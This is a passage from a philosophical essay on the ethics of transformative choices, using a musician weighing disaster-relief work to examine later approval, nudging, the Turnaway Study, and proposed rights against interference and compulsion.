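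Howard thinks Rawls is too quick to dismiss later approval because the intervention caused it. Every value people hold has a history, and a pianist whose parents made her practise may have excellent reasons for loving music that have nothing to do with her parents. Her own objection is that people who rely on later approval consider only one possible future. If the father had left the boy's legs alone, the boy would have been glad of that too, and nobody would have had to wonder whether he was making the best of a bad situation. Breaking his legs took away most of the lives he could have led, and people whose options shrink often come to prefer what is left. Philosophers call such preferences adaptive. Even a father who loved clowning couldn't be sure that his son's gladness would be more than an adaptive preference.

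On Howard's view, someone may justify a decision by another person's future attitude if he can reasonably predict that the person would reasonably be glad of the decision and would reasonably have regretted the alternative. Often this is impossible to predict. Parents of a deaf baby may have to decide whether surgeons should fit a cochlear implant, a device that stimulates the hearing nerve. Howard expects the grown child to be reasonably glad either way. She concludes that the parents must decide on other grounds, not that either choice would be right. Harman thinks the implant is the better choice because she believes it is worse to be deaf than to hear. Howard doesn't share that belief, and her argument doesn't depend on it.

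By Howard's standard, the promise to Ana fails. She might be glad if she went, but if she stayed she would probably go on loving music and be glad she had stayed. Her friend might reply that she would feel guilty every time she read about an earthquake. Perhaps she would, but whether she would deserve the guilt depends on her duties, and he should address those instead. He is also in a weaker position than a parent. Howard concentrates on parents partly to set aside the question of who has the authority to decide, and partly because a young child's values are still forming. Ana's values are already formed, and her friend has no authority over her.

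### The same test in public policy

Governments can make a promise like the friend's. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the word "nudge" for changing how a choice is presented while leaving every option open, such as listing the salads first on a cafeteria menu. They proposed that a nudge is legitimate if it makes people better off "as judged by themselves". Pettigrew (2023) spells out this test in *Nudging for changing selves*. The planner imagines asking people about the nudge afterwards, when they have all the evidence, all the time they need and none of their usual biases, and the nudge passes if they would approve of it.

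The test works well enough for nudging customers towards salads, because most of them wanted to be healthy before they saw the menu. It works less well when the nudge changes what people want. Pettigrew imagines a man who prefers to stay childless, and a government that nudges him into adopting. He bonds with the child and would tell the planner he was delighted, so the nudge passes the test, but only because it changed his preferences. Pettigrew credits this objection to a 2019 paper by Paul and Sunstein, the latter of whom helped invent the test. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, add that the test often gives no single answer for transformative choices, since people may be happy whichever option they choose.

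Pettigrew shows that approval both before and after a change isn't enough to justify it either. Suppose a man values becoming a parent at 128 and staying childless at 120. If he adopts, he will come to value parenthood at 12 and childlessness at 8. He would approve, both before and after, of being nudged to adopt, though by his own estimate his life would have become far worse. If he stayed childless, he would slightly regret it but still value his life at 120.

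Pettigrew therefore has each self answer by its weighted total, using the method for combining present and future selves that Ana has already tried. This blocks the nudge for the unhappy parent but, surprisingly, allows it for the happy one, a nudge that Pettigrew first presented as illegitimate. Before adopting, the happy parent values childlessness at 12 and parenthood at 8; afterwards, he values parenthood at 128. With three quarters of the weight on his present self, adopting scores 38 against 12 for staying childless. Even if his present self had 95 per cent of the weight, adopting would still score higher, by 14 to 12. Anyone who thought the government had no business changing this man's mind will probably still think so. But Pettigrew adds that the planner must know the man's weights, or have strong evidence of what he would choose, and that such knowledge is hard to get.

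A smaller point in Pettigrew's paper may be more useful to Ana. It matters whether the planner imagines asking people if they are glad they made the choice or glad that somebody nudged them into it. After ten years, Ana might be glad to be a relief worker and still resent the way her friend talked her into it, and both reactions could be justified.

### What the later self may no longer see

So far the argument has granted that the later Ana would be a good judge. *What must be lost* (Bailey 2023) gives a reason to doubt that she would be the best judge available, even though she would have lived both lives. Bailey argues against Paul's assumption that people lack the understanding to choose authentically only when the life on offer is new to them. But if Bailey is right about what people lose when they change, the second step of the friend's argument is weaker too.

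Bailey focuses on what she calls a sensibility, a person's emotional orientation to the world. It affects which features of things someone notices and how they strike her, and it is distinct from her considered judgment. A pedantic reader, for example, may decide that split infinitives are harmless but still wince at them. His irritation makes a kind of sense to him because the sentence looks irritating. When a sensibility changes, things that used to look lovely may come to look silly or dull, though they have not changed.

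People who change risk losing an accurate memory of how they felt before. Psychologists have found that people partly rebuild their memories, filling the gaps with what they feel now. In studies by the psychologist Linda Levine and her colleagues, the more people's view of an event had changed, the less accurately they remembered their emotions about it. People in such studies seldom remember a good feeling as a bad one, but they do misjudge how strong it was. Bailey gives the example of someone who loves quiet evenings at home and then becomes a keen party-goer. Her new distaste for staying in may make her remember being less content than she was.

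Bailey accepts that people don't entirely forget what their old feelings were like, since they couldn't feel nostalgia if they did. Her other argument is stronger because it would hold even if memory were perfect. As a child she adored rococo art, the ornate eighteenth-century style, and now she likes only symmetry and plain forms. She remembers how much she admired Fragonard's painting *The Swing* and what the admiration felt like. But when she looks at it now, the frills immediately strike her as awful, and she can't see them as awful and wonderful at the same time. So although she knows she once found the painting beautiful, she can no longer see what there was to admire or make sense of her old feeling from the inside.

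The same thing could happen to Ana. After ten years in the field, she might remember spending three happy weeks on the phrasing of a single slow movement, and still believe it was worth doing. But if she now sees every hour as one in which someone needs water, she may be unable to see why it was worth doing. When she then says she's glad she left music, she is comparing a life whose value she feels every day with one she only believes was valuable.

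How bad this is depends on one's view of value. If music was valuable only because Ana cared about it, she loses sight of nothing when she stops caring. If she used to overrate it, as her friend may well think, she now judges it more accurately. Bailey's worry applies to people who believe that music has a beauty that a person can become unable to appreciate, as most musicians probably do. Some changes are also less thorough. Some people move between two social worlds and keep a different sensibility for each, and Ana might manage this if she kept playing in the evenings.

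The present Ana isn't a better judge either, because she can't feel the point of relief work as she feels the point of music. On Bailey's argument, neither self has special authority. But the friend needs the later self to have it, because his whole promise is that Ana would agree with him in ten years.

### How people judge a life they tried to avoid

The Turnaway Study provides some evidence about how people later judge a change they did not want. It followed women in the United States who sought abortions between 2008 and 2010, including some whose clinics turned them away because their pregnancies were too advanced. Researchers telephoned 956 women from 30 clinics twice a year for five years (Harris, Roberts and colleagues, 2014, *Perceived stress and emotional social support among women*).

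*Does abortion reduce self-esteem and life satisfaction?* (Biggs, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2014) compared women who came just before their clinic's time limit and had an abortion with women who came just after it and could not. A third group had abortions in the first three months of pregnancy. The study's strength is that women on either side of a limit are likely to be similar in other ways, so a later difference between them is probably due in large part to whether they had the abortion. According to *Decision Rightness and Emotional Responses to Abortion in the United States* (Rocca, Kimport and colleagues, 2015), the researchers chose clinics that had the latest limit of any within 150 miles.

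A week after the clinics turned them away, 65 per cent of the women still wished they could have had the abortion. That fell to 12 per cent after the birth, 7 per cent by the child's first birthday and 4 per cent after five years. Secular Pro-Life, an anti-abortion group, quotes these figures from the book about the study. Snyder (2024), writing for another anti-abortion group, takes a breakdown of the first figure from a 2021 journal article, in which 59 per cent said yes and 6 per cent didn't know. The 65 per cent therefore seems to include some undecided women. Even so, a large majority of those who had wished for an abortion no longer did soon after the birth.

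The study strongly supports the first step of the argument Ana's friend makes, that people come to prefer what happened. But nearly all of the 667 women in the study who had abortions also still said after five years that it had been the right decision, according to UCSF (2020), the researchers' university. The two groups' percentages are not closely comparable, because one group judged a decision and the other reported a wish. Both results still fit Harman's point that people can be glad whichever way things go. If later approval justified what led to it, the study would justify both giving these women abortions and refusing them.

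The researchers' interviews also suggest why the wish faded. Some women came to see the refusal more favourably as they bonded with the child, while women who placed the baby for adoption tended to report more negative feelings about it. Harman's account would predict this, because she holds that love for a particular child makes the later preference reasonable. A woman who no longer wishes she had had an abortion may simply be unable to wish that her four-year-old didn't exist. This is a good reason for her not to regret the past, but it doesn't show that she was wrong to want an abortion or that the clinic benefited her by refusing. It also doesn't settle the moral status of the fetus, on which much of the wider dispute depends.

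These women were worse off in several ways. A 2023 review, *The end of Roe v. Wade*, reports that four years later they were three times as likely to be unemployed as the women who had abortions. They had more debt and lower credit scores, and the children they already had scored lower on tests of development, especially in language and self-help. About half of the women who sought abortions were already living below the federal poverty line. Biggs and colleagues found that women the clinics turned away had lower self-esteem and life satisfaction at first. The American Public Health Association (2019) quotes Diana Foster, who worked on the study, as saying that having a baby doesn't permanently derail a woman's life but "does set you off course for several years". So someone can stop wishing that things had gone differently and still be worse off because of what happened.

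A feeling of regret also differs from the preference that Harman has in mind. A week after seeking an abortion, 41 per cent of the women who had one near the time limit felt some regret and 90 per cent felt relief, so many of them felt both, according to figures from the Guttmacher Institute, a research organisation that supports abortion rights. Among the women whom the clinics turned away, 50 per cent felt regret and 49 per cent felt relief. A survey with questions only about regret would miss the relief, and a woman who ticked "yes" might still think that she had done the right thing.

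Only 38 per cent of the women approached for the study took part, according to the news site Newser, and critics have objected that those who refused may have felt differently. The study also left out women who never reached a clinic, perhaps because they couldn't raise the money.

The comparison shows how one group fared on average beside another, but no woman lived both lives, so nobody can say how a particular mother would have judged the five years she didn't have. A larger sample wouldn't remove this main difficulty. But the comparison includes people who took the other path, and it recorded what the women wished in the first week, before their feelings could affect their memories. A survey asking parents whether they regretted having children would do neither, nor would interviews with people just back from a psychedelic retreat, however sincerely they praised it.

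The relief organisation could do something similar for Ana by keeping in touch with both the applicants it narrowly accepted and those it narrowly rejected. If both groups were content after ten years, she would know that people like them tend to settle into whichever life they get, although all the applicants would have wanted to go.

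## Whether others may interfere with someone who wants to change

Suppose Ana decides to go. Her friend no longer needs to persuade her, and her fellow musicians are now the people most likely to get in her way. One of them, Ben, has played with her for ten years and thinks she is making a terrible mistake. He could argue with her, exaggerate the dangers, threaten to tell her parents something she would rather they didn't know, or hide her passport. Akhlaghi counts all of these as interference and asks when, if ever, anyone may use them to prevent another person's transformative choice.

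Akhlaghi's own cases are ordinary. Jack hopes to spend his life in the village with Jill, his childhood sweetheart, and considers trying to stop her from taking up a full scholarship at a distant university. Shireen considers stopping her best friend, Siavash, from leaving a well-paid city job to become a schoolteacher. Charlie considers stopping his brother Adam from becoming a parent. Jack has a selfish motive, but Akhlaghi thinks it is unclear what Shireen and Charlie are permitted to do even if they have none.

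### The answers Akhlaghi rejects

An obvious answer is that Ben may step in if the change would be bad for Ana. It could leave her with less knowledge or understanding, make her a worse person, or make her worse off. Akhlaghi objects that in the standard cases nobody has good reason to believe beforehand that a change will turn out badly. Someone who has already done relief work knows more about it than Ana does, but he only knows how it changed him. When they hold their first babies, Charlie might feel unconditional love, while Adam, who has a different history, might feel fear and resentment. It can even be unclear whether a change was good or bad.

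Akhlaghi thinks it is too quick to conclude that nobody may ever interfere. In his examples, one person wants to go on a killing spree and another wants to cut off their own body from the waist down. Nobody can know what either experience would be like for that person, yet others may clearly stop them both.

Akhlaghi makes the same two objections to two proposals about when Shireen may interfere. On the first proposal, she may interfere when doing so is in Siavash's best interests. She knows, for example, that he has expensive tastes and that as a teacher he would see less of his present workmates. On the second, she may interfere when his choice has a lower expected utility for him than the alternative, calculated as Ana tried to earlier. Akhlaghi's first objection is that Shireen can't know what Siavash's interests will be, or how much he will value teaching, until he has made the change.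 He might keep his friends and afford his tastes, or stop wanting either. His second objection is that if Siavash's present and future interests conflict, it seems arbitrary to judge by one set rather than the other whether she may interfere.

Akhlaghi's argument depends mostly on the assumption that people act permissibly only if they have good reason to believe that whatever makes the act permissible is true. If interference is permissible only when it serves the chooser's interests, and nobody can have good reason to believe that it does, then nobody may ever interfere. But people may stop the killer, so Akhlaghi concludes that both this proposal and the one about expected utility are false. A defender could drop the assumption and say that interference is sometimes permissible although nobody can tell when. Akhlaghi finds this implausible, because we can tell that interference is permissible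 in the killer's case.

This argument's standard for interfering is too high, because people can have good reason to believe something without knowing it. If Ana has twice broken down for months after seeing a stranger die, Ben has good reason to believe that thirty years of disaster relief would harm her, even though he can't know what it would be like for her. Present and future selves also don't always disagree. Ana would prefer not to have ruined lungs whether she stayed a musician or became a relief worker.

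The killer is also a strange test. Duarte d'Almeida and MacDonald describe all three rejected answers as accounts of interfering with someone for that person's own good, but people don't stop killing sprees for the killer's own good. Someone who thinks Shireen may protect Siavash's interests can easily add that people may also protect victims. The would-be self-mutilator is a fairer test because nobody else gets hurt, but there the natural reason to step in is that the injury would be terrible for the person who suffers it, which is more or less the best-interests answer.

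### The right and the duty

Akhlaghi draws three requirements from these failures. Whether someone may interfere shouldn't depend on knowing if the experience will be good or bad, or on future interests or consequences that nobody can know. A good answer should also make clear whether people owe their duties to the chooser as she is now or to the person she may become.

He answers them by appealing to a right to revelatory autonomy, which is each person's right to decide whether to find out who she would become by making a transformative choice. Everyone else has a matching duty not to interfere. Ben therefore has to start from the fact that the decision is Ana's, and he doesn't have to predict how her life would go.

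Akhlaghi insists that this is more than an ordinary right to autonomy. If Ben had only a general duty to respect Ana's autonomy, he could ask whether to respect Ana the musician or Ana the relief worker, who might want different things from him. The right to revelatory autonomy belongs to the person who faces the choice. If Ana becomes a relief worker, she will have the same right over the transformative choices she faces then, such as whether to come home and marry, but her later self has no say in her present choice. But it isn't clear that this distinction requires a new right, because ordinary rights over one's own life already belong to the person deciding. When a surgeon asks a patient for consent, nobody thinks that she should also consult the patient as he will be after the operation.

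Duarte d'Almeida and MacDonald complain that Akhlaghi argues for the right quickly, saying only that people very plausibly have it and that it rests on the value of making oneself. Silver is more sympathetic. He points out that the right could follow from either of the two standard theories of what rights are for, that they protect a person's will or that they protect her interests.

The duty is not absolute. Akhlaghi holds that people may interfere if stronger moral reasons outweigh the right, and only then. His college, Christ's College, Cambridge, summarises this as "if and only if". As stated, the "if" permits too much. Suppose Ben learns that the relief organisation often pays its staff months late. That might be reason enough for a phone call Ana doesn't want, but not for hiding her passport. Akhlaghi notes that the kind of interference, and whether the person asked for it, can affect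 how hard it is to justify, so he can repair the rule by asking whether the reasons outweigh the right against each particular means. He would then have to judge the phone call, the exaggeration, the threat and hiding the passport separately, and the right alone doesn't settle those judgments.

Some choices have more protection than others. Akhlaghi thinks it takes much less to justify interfering with someone's first cheeseburger than with her going to university, because university is much likelier to change her core preferences, identity and values. The more a choice is likely to do this, the stronger the reasons for interfering must be. This fits most cases well. Few people would feel that they had to apologise for talking a friend out of a cheeseburger. (It is a slightly awkward example, since a first cheeseburger hardly ever changes anyone's core values, and a choice that can't do that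 isn't transformative in Akhlaghi's sense.)

But suppose Ana wanted to join a cult whose recruits come to believe whatever the leader tells them. On this scale, her right to join would be about as strong as it can get, because hardly any choice is more likely to alter her values. Yet most people think this is where her friends have the best reason to intervene. Akhlaghi can say that the harm outweighs even a very strong right. But he must then claim to know that her new life would be bad for her, though she might love it. He treats the self-mutilator in the same way, arguing that the reasons to protect a friend from gratuitous harm plausibly outweigh the right to discover what such harm is like.

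### When an argument counts as interference

People who want to prevent a friend's choice usually argue against it and seldom obstruct it. The most surprising part of Akhlaghi's view is that even giving reasons may violate the friend's right. The University of Cambridge announced the paper with a warning to anyone who has told an adult friend or relative not to take a job, date someone, try skydiving or move abroad.

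The natural objection is that offering someone an argument always respects them. Ben offers evidence, and Ana remains free to reject it. Akhlaghi replies that Ben can respect Ana as a competent reasoner and still fail to respect her by not leaving her to make this particular decision, at this time, for herself.

To show how, Akhlaghi relies on the philosopher George Tsai, who argued in 2014 that rational persuasion can be paternalistic. Tsai thinks someone can give good reasons so early or so forcefully that the other person never gets to find and weigh them herself. If Ben rings Ana every morning with a new argument, each argument may be sound, but she will spend the week answering him instead of thinking about relief work. Tsai also thinks persuasion can show distrust of the other person's ability to reason, which is a failure of respect even on the ordinary view.

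Akhlaghi's other example is specific to transformative choices. Ben might tell Ana, "You'll hate it, I know you," as if he were specially placed to judge what the work would be like for her. On Akhlaghi's account, nobody can judge that until she has done it. By claiming that authority, Ben disrespects her part in making herself, even if he doesn't interfere with her ability to reason.

Both examples are convincing, but they don't support a duty as broad as the one Akhlaghi states. He defines all rational persuasion as interference, and the duty rules out interference unless something outweighs the right. Read strictly, the duty would require Ben to have an overriding moral reason to offer Ana a single calm argument over dinner. Yet the examples show only that it is wrong to argue too early, too hard or with false authority, and in his conclusion Akhlaghi says that rational persuasion "can"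 disrespect the right. In comments published by the University of Cambridge, he allowed that it can be justifiable to give factual information when someone asks for it. According to Christ's College, he isn't claiming that people should make all transformative choices completely alone.

This doesn't settle whether someone may volunteer facts that nobody asked for. Suppose Ben hears that the organisation has twice left staff behind in a war zone, and Ana doesn't know and hasn't asked. If he keeps quiet out of respect for her self-authorship, she will decide with less understanding, and it would be odd to call that a gain in autonomy. Akhlaghi could say that the danger outweighs her right, but it seems simpler to say that telling her once, plainly, doesn't interfere with her decision at all.

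Mitchell and Douglas (2024), in *Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online*, also argue that rational persuasion, or persuading people by giving them reasons, can be a "pro tanto" wrong, meaning one that other considerations may outweigh. They add that online platforms have features especially conducive to wrongful persuasion. Because their argument isn't limited to transformative choices, it supports Akhlaghi's suspicion of persuasion but weakens the case that a special right is needed to explain why persuasion can be wrong.

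Chipp-Miller and Davia (2026), in *Expressive Action, Meaning, and a New Threat to Deliberative Autonomy*, argue that what an action expresses often depends on the reasons behind it. They think people have a moral interest in keeping opportunities to express themselves through such actions, and that well-meaning interventions can undermine those opportunities. Ben could do this to Ana without giving her any bad arguments. If he begs her to stay and she does, she may have stayed out of love for music or to spare his feelings, and she may no longer be able to show which. Had he said nothing, her staying would have expressed something about her and music. This gives him a reason for restraint that doesn't depend on how well he can predict her life.

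By contrast, *Identity and influence* (2023) rejects the idea that a change deserves extra suspicion just because it comes from other people. Dramatic changes, especially sudden ones, call for scrutiny, but on this view people should examine the change itself, not whether it started inside or outside them. Jill's wish to go to university had a source too, perhaps a teacher or a novel, and nobody calls it less her own for that. If Ben brings Ana to see that she has been treating music as trivial out of guilt, she may be better for it.

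I think this objection succeeds against any general suspicion of influence, since friends influence each other. It is weaker against the claim that the final decision is Ana's, because even if Ben's influence is excellent, he would have no right to hide her passport.

### Whether the right is needed

Duarte d'Almeida and MacDonald go further and deny that there is any right to revelatory autonomy. They object to the set of choices it covers, and they argue that it explains what people can know, and when interference is permissible, no better than the answers Akhlaghi rejects.

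The objection about knowledge largely succeeds when people interfere for the chooser's own good. Akhlaghi says that nobody needs to know anything about future interests to apply his account. Deciding whether Ana has the right doesn't require that knowledge, but deciding whether harm to her outweighs the right does. He could reply that some harms, surely including the loss of half one's body, are obvious however they feel from the inside. But a defender of the best-interests answer can say the same, and then Akhlaghi has lost his main reason for rejecting it. His account does better when the danger is to other people, since nobody needs to know what killing would be like for the killer, but there he has no advantage over anyone who thinks that killing is wrong.

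The right also adds little to the explanation of why people may stop the would-be killer. Suppose he is a hired gunman who has already murdered forty people. Another murder would teach him nothing and wouldn't alter his values, so his revelatory autonomy isn't at stake. People may stop him for the same reason that they may stop the novice, and nobody owes the novice a fuller explanation afterwards. Akhlaghi says that interference is permissible when something outweighs the right, but he admits that a complete answer would have to establish how strong the right is and what can outweigh it. He calls his proposal a framework, which is fair, and it can still be useful if it makes people ask for a justification where they hadn't thought they needed one, as with Jack and the scholarship.

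Duarte d'Almeida and MacDonald call the right over-inclusive because, on its most plausible reading, it can't hold for a wide range of transformative choices. The killing spree looks like one of these. A more ordinary case would be a father of two small children who decides to enter a silent monastery. The choice may well be transformative, and his wife tries to talk him out of it. On Akhlaghi's account, she needs reasons strong enough to outweigh his right to discover who he would become. It seems truer to say that he never had a right to settle this without her. Akhlaghi could answer that the children's needs easily outweigh the right, so she may argue with him either way. But on that account she would still need to justify arguing with him, and I doubt that she does.

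They call Akhlaghi's right under-inclusive because people would also have it when making many choices that are unlikely to be transformative. Harman is an example, since by Paul's definition having a child didn't transform her. If the right protected only transformative choices, Harman's friends could have campaigned against her having a baby without infringing it, but they would have had to be careful with a woman who had never held one. Yet Harman's decision was as much her own as the other woman's was hers. The friends also couldn't have known which case they were dealing with, because whether an experience is transformative for someone usually becomes clear only afterwards.

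A further difficulty is that Akhlaghi describes the duty as covering people who undergo transformative experiences "to discover who they will become". Ana is going because people are dying, not to discover anything, so on a literal reading the duty wouldn't protect her. He presumably means that anyone who makes a transformative choice will discover who she becomes, whatever her motive. That reading covers Ana, but it makes it harder to see why the right should protect discovery in particular, when Ana cares that nobody else should decide how she spends her life.

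His best reply to the charge of under-inclusiveness would be that one right needn't cover every case. A right against torture isn't defective for failing to cover theft, and an ordinary right to autonomy could protect Harman while a right to revelatory autonomy protected Ana. He would then have to show that transformative choices need a kind of protection that the ordinary right doesn't give.

We can test this by asking how far a more general right would go. *An Intuitive, Abductive Argument for a Right against Mental Interference* describes a case, *Spiked Coffee*, in which someone interferes with the mind of a man named Lucien. It suggests that he may have a right against interference with his "autonomous thought", in which he exercises control, or with his "rational thought", in which he responds to reasons. Rights like these would protect Ana against drugs and probably against manipulation,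 whether or not her choice was transformative. They would protect her less well against Ben's sound arguments, because these work through her capacity to respond to reasons. His calling every morning might still interfere with her control over her own thinking.

That leaves the claim that Ben can't know what the work would be like for her. This does set transformative choices apart, and Akhlaghi was right that it matters to other people as well as to the chooser. But we can explain why it matters without a new right. Ben shouldn't speak with authority he lacks, just as he shouldn't recommend a surgeon he has never heard of. If he says, "I'd hate it, and I worry that you would," he has said something true, and she can decide what to make of it. So I side with Duarte d'Almeida and MacDonald on the right and with Akhlaghi on the need for caution. People should be slow to press others about such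 choices and should drop the subject when asked, because people have a general right to run their own lives and because we should be honest about our evidence.

Anyone who still accepts Akhlaghi's right faces another puzzle, because the duty he proposes applies only to people who would prevent a transformative choice. In the weeks before Ana decided, Ben would have had to justify every argument he made for her staying, while her friend could have spent each evening urging her to leave without violating any duty Akhlaghi describes. Nothing Akhlaghi says about persuasion supports this difference. The friend knew no better than Ben what relief work would be like for Ana, and could argue just as early and forcefully.

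## Whether a person has a right to refuse

Silver's paper addresses this gap by asking when people may compel someone to make a transformative choice, whereas Akhlaghi asked when they may stop someone from making one. Silver uses "compel" in a weaker sense than usual. He imagines two people walking towards each other on a footpath. One moves decisively to her right. The other could keep straight on and leave her to dodge him, but he ought to move to his right because she moved first. In Silver's sense she has compelled him, though she has done nothing wrong and he could still have done otherwise.

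Compelling someone on a footpath needs hardly any justification. Silver's intuition is that it needs much more when the other person would be changed by what they are compelled to do. The footpath example also shows that people can compel each other without speaking. Suppose Ana's friend is the only interpreter on his team, and Ana is the only other person he knows who speaks the language. If he resigns, she has a stronger reason to go than she had the day before. She can hardly complain if he resigned because he was exhausted, but she can if he did it to leave her no decent way of refusing. So compelling someone, in this thin sense, may need a justification but isn't always wrong.

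### Connor, Samuel and the spouse

In *The Terminator*, Kyle Reese, a soldier from the future, tells Sarah Connor that she will have a son who will lead humanity in a war against intelligent machines. Nobody in the film asks her whether she wants one. Silver changes the story so that Reese demands that she become pregnant for the sake of humanity. Having the child would change her permanently, which makes this different from demanding a large but fixed amount of her time or money. In the film, she can't believe she will become the woman Reese describes, because she isn't tough or organised and can't balance her chequebook. Silver thinks there is a case that she ought to have the child, but that demanding it would wrong her.

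Samuel is seventeen and has earned enough credits to start university a year early, but he could also stay for his last year of high school. Silver accepts that parents may make a boy of this age go to school, but he thinks they would wrong Samuel by forcing him to go to university instead, even if going early were the smarter decision and made him happier in the end. Silver thinks Samuel deserves his last year of school, even though it probably wouldn't transform him.

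In the remaining case, one spouse gets a job in a very different culture and asks the other to come. Silver thinks it is wrong to expect the other spouse to go, even if nobody demands it, and that the expectation becomes less appropriate the more different life there would be.

From these cases Silver infers a right to self-affirmative autonomy. Someone who has the choice may decline a transformative experience, and in doing so affirm the life she has led and the person she has been. The right holds even if the change would make both her and society better off, and even if her life so far hasn't been a good one. Akhlaghi's right protects people in finding out who they will become. Someone who refuses isn't trying to find anything out, and Silver calls her decision "un-adventurous and un-exploratory". He isn't certain that these are two separate rights, though. Depending on how philosophers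 ought to count rights, they may be parts of one general right to decide whether to have transformative experiences.

Silver describes the right in two ways that aren't quite equivalent. He first describes a right against being compelled, which would protect anyone who refused for any reason. His definition then mentions affirming who one has been, and not everyone who refuses is doing that. Ana might stay because she is afraid of flying or too tired to think about it, and her friend would still be wrong to make her go. It seems best to treat self-affirmation as the reason refusals deserve protection, not as something a person must have in mind when she refuses.

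### Whether the change is what makes it wrong

Each case contains something besides the transformation that could explain why the pressure is wrong. Reese wants the use of Connor's body, Samuel's parents may be overstepping, and one spouse may be treating the other unfairly. We can test this by imagining an equally burdensome demand that would not transform the person. If that demand seems just as wrong, the transformation may not be part of what makes the pressure wrong.

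Suppose the human army needs Connor's blood instead of her son. Reese demands that she spend nine months in a hospital bed giving it, in some pain, after which she will go home with the same plans and tastes. This seems to wrong her about as much as demanding that she have a child. Silver partly concedes this. He says that pressure to have children is so invasive that it may confuse people's intuitions, and that demanding a second child may seem just as inappropriate, although a second is less clearly transformative. He therefore turns to cases with less interference. But these points are also evidence against his view, because they suggest that the demand on Connor's body matters more in his main example than the change in her does.

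Connor would still have an objection if Reese's demand didn't involve her body. Suppose Reese arrives with the baby and demands that she raise him. He could instead demand that she pay another family to do it, at a price that would keep her poor for eighteen years. Both demands are enormous, but she could object only to the first on the ground that she isn't a mother and doesn't want to become one. *Abortion restrictions and formative autonomy* helps explain this objection by arguing that people who choose for themselves whether to continue a pregnancy sometimes create their preferences rather than discover them, and so choose what kind of person to be. Someone who decided for Connor would take that choice from her even if he never touched her. This only partly supports Silver, since a woman deciding about a third child may be creating her preferences too.

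Samuel's case supports the right less than it seems to. If his parents instead moved him for his last year to a school across town where he knew nobody, he would lose his friends and his graduation but be much the same boy. If they did this only to improve his marks, many people would object as strongly as they would to sending him to university. Silver says Samuel deserves his last year at school, which Samuel would lose either way. As a strong student, he would probably go to university a year later anyway, in which case his parents are only deciding when he changes. Silver also accepts that people who are newly autonomous, or not quite autonomous yet, lack this right or have a weaker form of it, because their values aren't yet their own work. It is hard to see how he can then rely on a seventeen-year-old to show that the right exists.

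For the spouse, an equally burdensome demand might be a move to a dull town two hundred miles away, with the same language and customs, where the spouse would lose as much income and see as little of old friends. Expecting that without discussion would be unfair too. And if the couple had last moved for the spouse's career, to somewhere just as foreign, expecting the spouse to make the foreign move now would seem much more reasonable, although the change would be as great. So unfairness explains a good deal of this case. The expectation seems worse the more different the new life would be, but a very different culture is usually also lonelier and more expensive to move to, so this doesn't show that the difference itself matters.

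Silver's position looks strongest when the sacrifice is small and the change is large. Suppose one spouse wants the couple to join a religious community an hour away, where the members are kind, the houses are pleasant, and nearly everyone who joins comes to share the faith and is happy in it. Many people would rather their spouse expected them to move to the dull town, though by ordinary standards that is the bigger sacrifice. Or suppose Ana's friend knew of a one-week retreat that would end her love of music. If he pressed her to go, she could complain that he was trying to replace what she cares about, whereas if he pressed her just as hard to spend a week counting blankets in his warehouse, she would only think him a nuisance.

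Someone might reply that losing music is terrible by Ana's present values, and that this loss explains the difference. But she would not miss music after the retreat, and her complaint seems no weaker when she believes this. A loss of that kind is hardly distinct from the change Silver is talking about. People will disagree about these cases, but the cases give some support to the view that pressing someone to be transformed is a separate wrong. In Silver's three cases, it is mixed with other wrongs, which are often larger.

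### What kind of right it is

Silver says that people seem to have at least a privilege not to change. But Ana has a privilege to refuse only if she has no duty to go, and her friend thinks she does have that duty. If she claims the privilege, she is only denying what he said, and they still have to settle whether the good she could do creates a duty.

Stronger reasons cannot outweigh a privilege and leave it in place, as they can with a claim. If Ana acquires a duty to go, she no longer has a privilege to refuse. So if morality requires some people to change, as Silver allows that it may, those people have no privilege to refuse, and any right that still protects them must be of another kind. Connor may still have the privilege, because Silver suggests only that she ought to have the child, and people ought to do many things, such as ringing an elderly aunt, that they have no strict duty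 to do.

In a footnote he suggests, more broadly, that people have a standing over their own transformative choices that others lack. He borrows the idea of standing from philosophers who write about who is entitled to blame whom and analyse standing in terms of privileges and powers. A ship's captain can give a midshipman a duty to scrub the deck by ordering him to do it. Ana's friend can't give her a duty to go by telling her to. Hohfeld would have said that she has an immunity, meaning that somebody else lacks the power to alter her rights and duties. Ana can give herself the duty by making a promise.

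This helps to explain why a demand can be objectionable when an opinion isn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005, revised 2025) cites the philosopher Margaret Gilbert on demand-rights, which give their holder the standing to demand something. If Ana had promised the relief organisation that she would come, its director could demand that she come. Her friend can tell her that he thinks she ought to, but if he demands it he acts as though she owed it to him. But standing depends on who is asking, which complicates the Connor case. Reese's own life may depend on whether the boy is born, so if anyone could demand it of Connor, he could. In the same way, a woman trapped under a collapsed house is better placed than the friend to demand Ana's help, and it would be strange to tell her she had no standing to do so.

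Silver also suggests that the right may be a claim that each person has on herself, so that Ana might owe it to herself, as a matter of self-respect, to affirm who she is. The right would then not only allow her to refuse but also give her a reason not to go, even if nobody had pressed her to. He adds that people also have a right to change, and that changing would be a failure of self-respect only if it were capricious. This raises the question of whether Ana can owe herself anything, since she seems able to release herself from the obligation. The three cases don't help answer it, because in each of them the pressure comes from someone else. If they support any right, it is a claim against other people.

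### Having a duty to go and a right not to be made to

Ana could have a duty to go and still have a claim that nobody make her go. Philosophers call this combination a "right to do wrong", after a 1981 paper by the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron. Wright's master's thesis *Subjectivity and Fallibility* (2009) lists Waldron's examples. A lottery winner gives nothing to charity, someone works in support of an organisation with racist leanings, a campaign worker manipulates simple-minded voters, an athlete competes in a racially segregated event, and a man is rude in a railway carriage. All of them seem to have a right that nobody stop them, even though they seem to be acting wrongly. The lottery winner is the most like Ana, whose friend complains that she isn't helping.

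The name "right to do wrong" is a little misleading. As Wright points out, a general right to do wrong would defeat itself, because stopping people from exercising their rights is wrong, and so the right would also protect anyone who interfered with it. Herstein (2012), in *Defending the right to do wrong*, describes it instead as a right against the enforcement of one's own duty. If Ana has a duty to go, this right doesn't cancel it. She acts wrongly by staying, but her friend also acts wrongly if he locks up her instrument until she leaves.

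Waldron argues that rights protect whole ranges of choices that matter to how people define themselves, and that some choices in any such range will be wrong. For example, the right to free expression protects a racist speech because it protects speaking in general. Wright finds the argument incomplete. If rights exist to help people direct their own lives, Waldron needs to explain why we shouldn't ask in each case whether the particular choice does that. Saying that more options give more autonomy doesn't answer this, because a choice among many banal political remarks matters less than a single choice whether to criticise those in power.

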